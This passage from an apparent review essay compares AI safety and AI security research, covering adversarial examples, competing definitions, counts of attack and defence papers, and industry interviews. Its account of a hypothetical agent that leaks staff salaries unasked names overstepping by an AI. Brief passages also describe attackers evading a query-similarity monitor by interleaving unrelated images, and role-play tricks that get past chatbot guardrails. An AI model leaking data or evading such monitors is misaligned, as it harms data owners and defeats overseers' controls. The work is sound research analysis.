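Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most of this research would be better justified as machine learning than as security. They argued that errors caused by tiny changes are worth removing whether or not anyone exploits them, and that studying these errors may reveal how networks generalise. They made an exception for some of the research on spam and malware, the older tradition that Biggio and Roli had defended, because it started from realistic attackers.

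### The value of worst-case tests

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He held that the share of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. An attack that takes a single step along the gradient fools most undefended networks, even though the inputs it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions. A random sample of test cases would probably miss such a failure, so testers have to search for it.

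Goodfellow suggested choosing between models according to how often they will face an attacker. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the overall loss is

(1 − p) × expected loss + p × robust loss.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training added 10.5 percentage points of error on ordinary photographs and removed 49.3 points on attacked ones. It therefore reduces overall error only if p, the share of inputs that are attacked, is above 10.5 / (10.5 + 49.3), or about 18%. A spam filter may well receive that much hostile input, unlike a program that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. It also assumes that attackers make only small changes, which the rest of the paper disputes.

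Small-change tests are also useful for ruling defences out. An attacker who can change an image visibly can usually change it invisibly too, so a model that fails against an attacker limited to invisible changes will also fail against one without that limit. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence works. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the test in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions essentially trained the model to do well on the test itself and did not seem to work against other kinds of change.

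### Models inside larger systems

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) argues that failing a small-change test matters only if attackers can control individual pixels, which most can't. The team, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users. They agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the usual adversarial examples were not a significant concern in practice, but drew a different conclusion: the subject should stay within security, and researchers should study whole systems instead of single models.

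Many of the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model would fail to stop an invalid input, and the models after it would act on data they were never designed to handle. More accurate models would not have fixed this. Even attackers who knew every detail of the software and the models seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the researchers recommended that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. In video, objects designed to fool a model worked in some frames but not in others, and a defender could use that inconsistency to detect the attack.

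Standard security practice was also hard to apply to these systems. A programmer can strip forbidden characters from a web form, but often no simple rule defines an invalid photograph. Engineers usually fix a security flaw with a quick update, but some of these systems had to keep an old model running until the new one had processed enough data. Evtimov and colleagues did not name the products or count the flaws, so it is hard to judge how typical their findings are.

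Eykholt and colleagues, at IBM Research and Stony Brook University, put more of the blame on peer review. They argue that reviewers let attack papers assume too much and expect defences to be almost perfect. One of their examples is a 2023 paper about hospital staff evading a model that detects improper access to patient records. Even the less informed attacker in that paper would need to know of about 24,700 access requests from a single week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The attacker would also have to study the detection model without the hospital's IT staff noticing.

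There is a logical case for judging defences more harshly than attacks, because a defence is supposed to stop every attack and one counterexample refutes it, whereas an attack only has to work once. Eykholt and colleagues reply that "every attack" should include only those a realistic opponent could carry out. But reviewers have some reason to be suspicious of defences, since the 18 broken ones had all looked successful in their inventors' own tests.

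To show what attackers would face in a real system, Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor to their experiment. The monitor raises an alarm when recent queries are too similar, because attack programs send a model long series of nearly identical images. Against the adversarially trained network, an attacker who could see inside the model succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor and in 7 with it. Attackers did better when they sent unrelated images between their attempts. With 35 rounds of unrelated images between attempts, they succeeded in 25 trials, and with longer gaps they almost always succeeded. The monitor therefore raised the work factor without making the model harder to fool. It gave no false alarms on three large test sets, but it might in real use, because users may send the same photograph several times and people who compile test sets try to avoid such repeats.

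Eykholt and colleagues also counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. They suspect that harsh reviewing discourages work on defences. Attacks may also be easier to produce, and the count is consistent with both explanations.

### Whether intent separates safety from security

Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing safety from security by whether the harm is intended. By their definition, a safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, while a secure system withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) makes the same distinction for computing in general, based on whether there is an intelligent and malicious adversary.

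Lin and colleagues illustrate their argument with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, he knows noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. For that, Alice needs a code calculated with a secret key that Eve doesn't have. Accidents and attacks therefore require different tools, and researchers and funders should know which they are dealing with.

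The premise about tools is right, but it does not imply that there should be two separate fields. Alice's secret-key code also detects noise, so one tool can handle both problems. Four cases show that intent can also be hard to establish or irrelevant to the remedy.

A curious user might persuade a chatbot to break its rules by asking it to play a character. This user acts deliberately but means no harm, whereas Lin and colleagues describe security threats as both intentional and malicious. Qi and colleagues call such cases a grey area and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in public in 2016. The provider sees only the conversation, which might look the same if the user were a criminal, and would repair the model the same way in either case.

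Critics of research on such tricks say the tricks do little harm because a model's instructions for building a bomb, for example, are too naive to be of practical use. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is an important property of the system, so getting past it is a security failure even if the model's output is useless. They add that studying weak guardrails now helps prepare for more powerful models. This second argument has become more persuasive since 2024 because models have become much more capable.

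Suppose a subscriber asks a model for an email that impersonates a company's chief executive and requests a payment, and the model writes it without having to be tricked. Under the intent rule, this is a security problem because the subscriber means harm, but nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues' list of chatbot risks puts the generation of inherently harmful instructions under safety and intentional misuse under security, so the email could fit either category. They note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety risk and reserves "security" for technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code.

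Intent may matter more in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law a company with no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

**Training data corrupted by mistake.** A contractor's script swaps the labels "benign" and "malignant" on some medical scans. This is a safety problem under the intent rule, but if a saboteur had swapped the same labels, it would be a security problem. The resulting model would be identical. Evtimov and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a system was being attacked or had simply met something new, so engineers may have to respond before they know the cause. Even ordinary customisation can do the work of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*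 (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues with the title *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

The distinction still helps predict what will happen next. A faulty script swaps labels without regard to the damage, so a hospital can estimate the risk from past error rates. A saboteur would choose the most damaging labels and try something else once the hospital added a check.

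Suppose an agent preparing documents for a supplier attaches a spreadsheet of staff salaries. The intent rule classes this as a safety problem because nobody attacked the agent. Yet keeping data confidential is a central aim of computer security, and the obvious remedy is the security principle of least privilege, which would deny the agent access to salaries because it didn't need them for this task. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes a common definition of security in computing that doesn't mention intent, in which a policy divides the possible states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

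The leak is harder to classify if the agent sent the file to pursue a goal nobody gave it. The intent rule would then depend on whether software can count as an adversary, which Lin and colleagues' definitions don't settle.

Lin and colleagues allow for mixed cases such as prompt injection, but this doesn't help with the curious user or the leaked salaries. The rule is more useful for designers deciding whether a protection has to hold against someone who studies it and tries again. If it does, average performance on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide. Qi and colleagues observe that developers usually train guardrails on a fixed set of forbidden requests, and that these guardrails reduce accidental harm but still fail against deliberate attacks.

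### Other ways to draw the line

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety prevents a system from harming its surroundings, and security prevents the surroundings from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, attributes a short form of this distinction to Bloomfield and Rushby. Qi and colleagues also distinguish the two by direction of harm, alongside the distinction between accidents and attacks.

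Khlaaf objects to defining safety as the prevention of accidents, because a system can do harm while working as its makers intended. A self-driving car might take the correct lane for every turn and still force other drivers to brake sharply, so it needs a separate safety requirement that limits its effect on them. For the same reason, Khlaaf rejects the idea that an AI system is safe if it is aligned, meaning it does what people want. Developers who accept that idea can avoid asking whether what they want will harm others.

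The table applies three rules to the four cases: intent, direction of harm, and the policy of authorised and unauthorised states that Singhal describes.

| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | Authorised states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user gets past the rules | Unclear | Security, and also safety if the answer harms someone | Security |
| Customer gets help with fraud | Security | Safety | Security, if the provider forbids this use |
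| Script corrupts medical training data | Safety | Security for the model, safety for the patients | Security, if the policy forbids the change |
| Agent leaks salaries | Safety | Safety | Security |

No case is classified the same way under all three rules. The rule based on authorised states classifies the leak most clearly, but its results depend heavily on what the policy's writer chooses to authorise. For example, the fraudulent email would not count as a security failure if the provider's policy permitted it.

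### How AI safety took in robustness

AI safety researchers did not always treat attacks as part of their subject. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which concentrated on accidents and described security as a closely related field. In 2021 Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Nicholas Carlini had broken many published defences. The paper listed robustness first among four problems for safety research, alongside monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Robustness covered deliberate attacks as well as freak events such as the 2010 stock market "flash crash". The paper put hidden backdoors under monitoring, and the use of machine learning against cyberattacks under systemic safety.

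Hendrycks and colleagues shared several of the doubts Gilmer and colleagues had raised. They pointed out that malware doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program, and that someone trying to evade a copyright detector can simply rotate the image. They asked for more research on visible attacks and attacks the defender has not seen before. But they treated all of this as part of safety, partly because they thought that systems that could withstand a deliberate worst case might also withstand rare accidents.

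There is some evidence that defences against attackers can also make a model more robust to accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still made an image classifier more robust to common kinds of corruption. But they also cite CLIP, an OpenAI image model that copes unusually well with unfamiliar kinds of images, and attribute this largely to ordinary training on a huge and varied collection from the web. Robustness to accidents can evidently improve without any defence against attackers.

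Some writers on security make the opposite claim, that AI safety is a part of AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in its agenda dangers that safety researchers have long regarded as theirs, though it doesn't claim that all of AI safety belongs to security. One of its authors, Buck Shlegeris, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agenda draws on the views of more than 20 experts. They gave fifth place for cost-effectiveness to research on AI systems that attack the computers they run on, and ninth place for importance to formal verification, which aims to prove that a system can't take certain dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission.

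Gekker and colleagues would therefore count an AI system as a possible attacker, which answers the question about the leaking agent. Some of them also have a commercial interest in a broad definition. They disclose that several of them work for companies that sell red teaming or tools for monitoring agents, and that their recommendations could expand the market for both.

Other recent work on safety hardly depends on whether there is an attacker. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes dangers caused by an AI system's high competence, such as a takeover, from those caused by its incompetence. Both kinds can arise without a human adversary, though one could make either worse.

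Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that what AI companies call safety is mostly security. In their safety frameworks, companies set limits for their own models and check that the models stay within them. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on the values of society. Meta's framework promises to keep catastrophic risks within acceptable levels, but Singhal objects that Meta, rather than society, decides what is acceptable.

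Singhal's criticism of who sets the limits is good, but it works less well as a way of classifying research. If a regulator adopted the same limits after public consultation, the limits would come closer to Singhal's idea of safety, even though the engineers' tests had not changed. Singhal also objects that tests of a model alone can't show that the whole system, including the people who use it, is safe.

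### What each definition commits a field to study

Researchers who treat robustness to small changes as a machine learning problem can study it without describing an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that such work test models on whole families of distortions not used in training. Treating robustness as a security problem requires researchers to consider a real system and an attacker with limited resources, and to compare the attack with easier ones. The best defence may then be outside the model, a view that many researchers now take of AI agents.

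The division between accidents and attacks has already affected funding. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA funded defences against attacks through a separate programme. A project that compared accidents with attacks would not have fitted neatly into either programme.

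Anyone who defines safety by the harm a system does to its surroundings has to study those surroundings. Khlaaf recommends that developers first specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, as makers of self-driving cars do. General-purpose models have no such specification, so Khlaaf considers their risks impossible to assess. Security researchers who draw the same distinction between a system and its surroundings can focus on the system and test a guardrail without showing that anyone would be harmed.

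A broad definition of safety covers robustness and security, but people who adopt it may still neglect one or the other. Qi and colleagues searched one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration already had rules on managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity.

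Translation adds to the difficulty, because *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian can each mean either safety or security. The difference mattered in nuclear diplomacy because the United States found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Qi and colleagues warn that governments negotiating about "AI safety" could have different subjects in mind. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* proposes that Chinese engineers use *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security.

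## Counts of published papers by research community

Researchers who disagree about definitions may still study the same things, and counting their papers is one way to check. Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University made the most direct comparison in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, by sorting papers into attacks and defences and recording where each appeared.

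### Attacks and defences in 16 reviews

Zhang hand-labelled the papers cited in 16 systematization (SoK) papers from security conferences and from SaTML, a newer conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. A paper counted as an attack if it mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way of exploiting a weakness. It counted as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or limited such attacks, or proved that they could not succeed. Zhang left out surveys, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

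| Where the papers appeared | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence | Share of all 1,162 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 | 24% |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 | 54% |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 | 22% |

Security venues published less than a quarter of these papers but account for most of the imbalance between attacks and defences. Attacks outnumber defences by 126 overall and by 99 in security venues. Without those venues, the ratio of attacks to defences would be 1.06. AI venues published more than half of the papers, even though the reviews were written for readers interested in security. If reviewers tend to cite their own field, reviews from machine learning venues would give AI venues an even larger share.

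The four leading security conferences all published more attack papers than defence papers. USENIX Security had 3.50 attack papers for every defence paper, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had 3.00, the network security symposium NDSS had 2.33 and CCS had 1.95. The main machine learning conferences published slightly more defence papers than attack papers, with attack-to-defence ratios of 0.95 at ICLR, 0.84 at ICML and 0.82 at NeurIPS. The ratio at AAAI, a general AI conference, was 0.71.

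Computer vision conferences, which Zhang groups with AI, had the highest ratios of attack papers to defence papers, at 4.64 for CVPR, 10.00 for ICCV and 17.00 for ECCV. The ICCV and ECCV ratios are probably based on very few defence papers. A ratio of 17.00 could mean 17 attacks and one defence, and a second defence paper would then halve it. Still, the smallest counts that fit the three ratios add up to 78 attacks and 13 defences. Subtracting these from the AI total leaves 254 attacks and 284 defences, so AI venues outside computer vision published more defences than attacks. Zhang suggests that vision researchers came to rely mainly on attacks to expose weaknesses and measure robustness, while it was hard for defences to remain credible.

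### Why citations in reviews are not a census

Reviewers cite papers that suit their topic, and they cite well-known papers repeatedly. With duplicates included, the 16 bibliographies contained 787 citations of attacks and 563 of defences, a ratio of 1.40. Removing duplicates cut the attack count by 18% and the defence count by 8%, so the reviews had more attack papers in common. Zhang acknowledges that the result reflects how reviewers represent the field and doesn't directly measure its output.

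The ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which topics the reviews cover. One review, about attackers who can query a model but not see inside it, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, about certified robustness (proving that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer), cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Excluding the first review would lower the ratio before removing duplicates from 1.40 to 1.10. Excluding the second would raise it to 1.92, and excluding both would raise it to 1.51. The direction of the imbalance is more reliable than its size, since 12 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences (Zhang gives 11 in the text, but the accompanying table shows 12). The median review cites about 1.8 attacks per defence.

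Topics could also explain part of the difference between venues. Research on certified robustness appears mostly at machine learning conferences, and the review of it supplies 29% of all defence citations. A different set of topics might have made NeurIPS and ICML look less favourable to defence. The review with 172 attack citations covers a subject that researchers have studied mostly on images, which may have raised the ratios for vision conferences.

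Labelling requires judgement too. Zhang counts tools for avoiding facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but to someone who doesn't want to be tracked, they are protection. Swapping the attack and defence labels in the one review on this subject would lower the ratio from 1.40 to 1.26. Zhang doesn't report how often independent labellers agreed.

Recent papers are also missing, because a review takes time to write and publish. Zhang attributes the fall in the counts of both attacks and defences after 2022 to this delay. Attacks began to outnumber defences consistently around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021.

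Zhang also collected counts from a second group of surveys, on subjects from speech recognition to language models, and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence. This figure is probably too high, because averaging ratios gives too much weight to attack-heavy surveys. For example, a survey with five attacks per defence and another with five defences per attack are equally lopsided, but their ratios of 5 and 0.2 average 2.6. The 16 surveys with both counts cite 641 attacks and 442 defences in total, a ratio of 1.45, close to the 1.40 from the systematization papers. The group also includes surveys of deepfakes, which are mostly used to deceive people rather than AI systems.

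### Security conferences from 2019 to 2021

Counting papers from complete conference proceedings avoids selective citation. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta and Norton went through all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They identified 131 candidates from session headings, titles and abstracts, then excluded 43 on related subjects such as federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data. Two team members independently read each of the remaining 88 papers.

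Of these, 64 focused on attacks and 24 on defences, a ratio of 2.7. This supports Zhang's finding about security venues by a different method. The ratio may be slightly too high, because the team excluded papers on secure computation that did not consider an attack. Eykholt and colleagues' count of evasion papers for 2023 was even more skewed towards attacks. No comparable count of complete proceedings exists for the machine learning conferences, so the evidence that they lean towards defence is weaker.

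The 88 papers made up 5.7% of what the security conferences published. Those conferences published about 520 papers a year in that period, far fewer than machine learning conferences do. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, draws on 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025. Four machine learning and AI conferences published 76.5% of them, or about 8,800 a year. Yet Zhang's reviews cite only 2.3 times as many papers from AI venues as from security venues. Attacks on AI therefore seem to make up a much larger share of security research than of AI research. A 2023 report from Georgetown and Stanford put their share of AI research below 1%.

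Apruzzese and colleagues also found that 89% of the 88 papers tested only neural networks, 63% used images and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, meaning standard public datasets or models. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion detection. These were classification problems that security researchers already faced, and the older research on spam and malicious PDF files had started from them. By 2019, papers at security conferences more often started from the image datasets that machine learning researchers used to compare classifiers.

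Borrowing the same images lets a security researcher compare a result with hundreds of others. Some image studies don't borrow their subject, because people do attack face recognition and driver assistance products. Apruzzese and colleagues consider each paper legitimate on its own and object only to the pattern. They cite a 2020 malware study in which random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, outperformed neural networks in most experiments. Decision trees have no gradients, so attacks and defences that use gradients may not work on them.

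The concentration on neural networks can also sustain itself. One paper in the survey examined hidden backdoors only in neural networks, on the grounds that no research had yet shown other models to have them. Such research would require studying other models, which few people at these conferences did.

Security researchers usually insist on precise threat models, but the surveyed papers showed much confusion about what attackers know. In one paper, a "white-box" attacker knows both the model and its training data. In another, the same term describes an attacker who knows the model but not the data, which a third paper calls "gray-box". Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system. In about 80% of the papers, researchers attacked models they had built themselves. The same article describes cases from companies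 where attackers used much simpler methods.

The share of papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, as more researchers took up speech, graphs and games. But the total number of relevant papers rose from 23 to 41, so the number of image papers still grew slightly, to about 20.

### Language models since 2023

Language models are a new subject that the communities have in common. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at the same four security conferences and at four software engineering conferences. About half the papers studied the security or safety of the models. The rest used models as tools, for example to find flaws in code.

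Every one of the 72 papers had at least one of nine methodological problems, and their authors discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. Some researchers tested one model and drew conclusions about others. Some named a commercial model without identifying the version, although versions can differ in how well they resist attack. The count doesn't mean that all 72 results are wrong, because it includes problems that affected only part of a study and likely problems that couldn't be confirmed, such as test questions that may have been in a model's training data. Many of the problems arise from depending on models that companies train on undisclosed data and change without much notice, whereas public image collections stay the same between the experiment and the review.

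In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a larger count for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) analysed 932 preprints from 2023 to mid-2026. They used a language model to extract the attacks, merged different names for the same attack, and counted 2,521 distinct ones. People who checked a sample of 200 classifications judged 92% of them correct. Attacks that aimed to get past a model's safety training and obtain forbidden answers fell from 92% of the total in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

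Hijacking is closer to what security researchers have traditionally studied, because the attacker gains the power to act. But the shift doesn't show that security researchers have taken over the subject, since companies were giving models more tools in these years, which gave researchers from every community something new to attack. The papers came from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities, so they can't provide a ratio of attacks to defences.

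Inconsistent names still make attacks hard to count. Iyer and colleagues found one attack, a search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with forbidden requests, under 29 different names in 376 papers. A count by name would have included it many times.

The ratio of attacks to defences for language models varies widely between surveys. Four of the surveys that Zhang used concern these models, and together they cite 156 attacks and 86 defences, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The ratios in the individual surveys range from 0.8 to 5.1. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, covers 198 works that propose attacks, defences or both. It also considers 81 publications that survey or classify the subject, about one for every 2.5 original works.

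### Where defences and research on tables appear

A count of defences alone also points to machine learning. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents software for testing what happens when developers combine several defences, and tallies the sources of the candidate defences.

| Venue | Works collected |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 11 |
| ICML | 9 |
| ICLR | 8 |
| CCS | 3 |
| USENIX Security | 2 |
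| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 1 |
| NDSS | 1 |
| Other conferences and journals | 15 |
| Sources outside academic publishing | 4 |
| Total | 54 |

Of the works that Sharma and colleagues chose, 52% came from the three machine learning conferences and 13% from the four security conferences. In Zhang's data, 57% of the defence papers came from AI venues and 17% from security venues. The similarity may point to a wider pattern, but Sharma and colleagues chose works to cover a range of techniques, including some that make models fairer or easier to explain rather than defend them against attackers.

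Research on tabular data, meaning records arranged in rows and columns, is much less concentrated, although banks, hospitals and network monitors depend on such data. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers proposing attacks on models that use tabular data. The papers appeared in 46 venues, counting the five preprints as one venue. Cybersecurity and AI venues published 14 each, data mining venues eight, systems engineering venues five and networking venues three. The other nine appeared elsewhere. No community dominated the subject, and Dyrmishi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks and more collaboration between disciplines.

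Attacks on tables need different rules from attacks on images. An attacker can't change a date of birth, and a total must still equal the sum of its parts. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one entry in a loan application, but the application then describes a different applicant, whom the bank may be right to refuse. The usual limit on the size of a change therefore doesn't guarantee that the altered record is realistic or means the same thing. Even so, most gradient-based attacks on tables are adapted from attacks on images.

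This count also depends on vocabulary. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched databases for papers that used the phrase "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", then followed citations to and from the papers they selected. The earliest study they identified dates from 2018, but Biggio and colleagues had already attacked malware detectors in 2013 by changing keyword counts, which fit naturally into a table. A search for the newer terms is likely to miss some older security research.

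The choice and labelling of venues cause similar difficulties. *Whose Safety?* covers ten venues in machine learning, language processing and ethics, but no security conference. It includes the first two groups because they host most peer-reviewed technical safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of links between authors, puts SaTML among conferences on ethics and safety, while Zhang lists it as a security and privacy venue. A SaTML paper could therefore count towards either community.

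### Why attacks outnumber defences

Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to the unequal standards of proof that Eykholt and colleagues had also criticised. In federated learning, for instance, attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates that devices send, and they often do best when an update comes from a single training example. Defenders have to show that their methods work in more realistic conditions too.

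Researchers can also claim novelty more easily with attacks, because every new model is another target. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise observe that researchers tend to see attack papers as more novel. According to Zhang, discovering a weakness can remain prestigious after the particular attack stops working, while people see a defence as a temporary repair. Defences can also interfere with one another, since a method that makes a model harder to fool may make it leak more private data.

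Other explanations concern money and secrecy. A laboratory with fairly ordinary equipment can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it, but preventing this may require redesigning the hardware. Companies can make such changes but have little reason to publish them. Zhang cites a review of attacks that copy models from users' devices, whose authors knew of no industry defences against several of the threats. Some defences may have existed but gone unpublished.

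These explanations are plausible, but most should apply wherever researchers publish, so they don't explain why ICML and NeurIPS have more defence papers than attack papers in Zhang's data while security conferences have far more attack papers. One possible reason is that a new defence can raise a benchmark score, which matters more to machine learning reviewers than to security reviewers. Another is the mix of topics in the 16 reviews. Citation counts can't distinguish between the two.

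Zhang considers two objections to the conclusion that the field should do more to encourage defence. One is that the present balance may be right, because researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and premature defences could mislead people. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought. Zhang accepts this for newer subjects, but replies that researchers have spent years mapping attacks such as adversarial examples and model extraction. If the imbalance were limited to an early stage, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew.

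That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap is a difference between two growing numbers. If a field goes from 12 attacks and 10 defences a year to 120 and 100, the gap grows from 2 to 20 while the ratio stays the same. Researchers also have to map each new kind of system afresh, because years of experience with altered photographs teach them little about what happens when a language model can read email and send replies.

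The other objection is that the field has enough ideas for defences but lacks people to turn them into working protection. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Of the 35 published techniques they examined, 11 had no public code, 6 had bugs the researchers could not fix, and 4 worked only with tabular data, which their software did not handle. They reproduced or replicated results for the remaining 14. Publishing more papers of the same kind would do little for someone trying to protect a product. Zhang largely concedes this but argues that defences kept inside companies don't add to researchers' shared knowledge of what works.

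Zhang's remedies are similarly general. Zhang wants more public research on defences, more realistic tests of them, more institutional support for the engineering and maintenance needed to use them, and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang doesn't ask for fewer attack papers or for equal numbers of attack and defence papers, and leaves the design of specific incentives to future research.

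That design depends on the cause. If reviewers judge defences too harshly, a conference could change its review criteria, but this would do little if the main obstacle is the cost of new hardware, or if companies already have good defences and keep them secret. Published papers show which subjects and methods reached an audience, but not which papers reviewers rejected or which projects researchers never began. Conference organisers could supply some of the missing evidence by reporting how many attack and defence papers they receive and accept. A lower acceptance rate for defence papers of similar quality would suggest that reviewers are the cause, while similar rates and many more attack submissions would suggest that the cause is choices researchers make before submitting.

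## Interviews and surveys inside companies

A published defence takes effect only once a company builds it into a product, and in many companies it is unclear who should do that. Data scientists usually build the models, while a separate security team looks after networks, accounts and servers. Companies therefore have the same division between machine learning and security as academia. Most of the interviews and surveys date from before companies widely deployed language models, when practitioners mainly used machine learning to forecast sales, sort images or assess customers.

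### Data scientists and the security team

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies leave their models undefended. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and interviewed them for 80 minutes on average. Participants needed at least a year's experience at a company building predictive models or gathering data for them. Their projects ranged from valuing houses to analysing classified military data. The advertisement did not mention security, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in it. The interviewers asked first about training and current work, then about security, and then about adversarial machine learning.

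Nearly half of the participants did not know what adversarial machine learning was, and only one had built a defence against it. Several thought machine learning and security were unrelated. One data engineer called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields" and did not want to learn more. Others knew their training data had to stay confidential but had not considered that a trained model might reveal it.

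The participants' training had taught them little about the security of AI systems. Three had studied it at university, all on master's programmes, but none of them could describe a defence in any detail. Nobody had come across it in an online course, although many had learned machine learning that way. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Several companies held talks or competitions to broaden their data scientists' knowledge, but no participant remembered a security colleague taking part. Some had heard of attacks on models only through podcasts or social media.

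Participants routinely tested their models for accuracy, and some tried odd inputs, but only one had tested a model's vulnerability to attack. None watched for attacks after release. One participant, whose company let customers query its models online, believed that adversarial examples would work only if the attacker had broken into the company's systems. Mink and colleagues point out that attackers can construct adversarial examples without knowing a system's inner workings, so they would probably not need to break in.

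Companies had generally not decided who should protect models, and only one participant reported a dedicated team. A data scientist and manager in banking described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. When the interviewers asked who should build defences, participants named security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the owner of the company, whether or not these people knew anything about machine learning. Some participants took responsibility anyway, including one who had removed private information from a dataset without being asked.

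Data teams were also isolated from one another. This matters for poisoning because the attacker tampers with data while one team is collecting it, and the damage may appear only after another team has trained and released the model. Several data scientists did not know how their colleagues had gathered or checked the data. One data engineer knew little about the models that would use the data. Some participants assumed that a client's data was safe without knowing whether the client had protected it.

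Deadlines, budgets and the need for accuracy also limited the use of defences. One participant said that short projects left no time for them. Another, who worked for a defence contractor and saw attacks regularly, estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. A third said that a bank would refuse to lose money through lower accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt rather than the people who built the model. Most of those who could change a model did not think its security was their job, and security staff seldom worked on the model.

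Mink and colleagues wanted to identify obstacles, not to measure how common they are, and they warn that practitioners on Upwork may not represent other practitioners. A freelancer may also know little about how a client is organized, and could easily assume that a security team they have never met does nothing to secure models.

### Security staff and start-ups

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations about how they protected their models and which attacks they feared. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some cases one person did both jobs. Most of the organisations were large, and most worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and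 cybersecurity.

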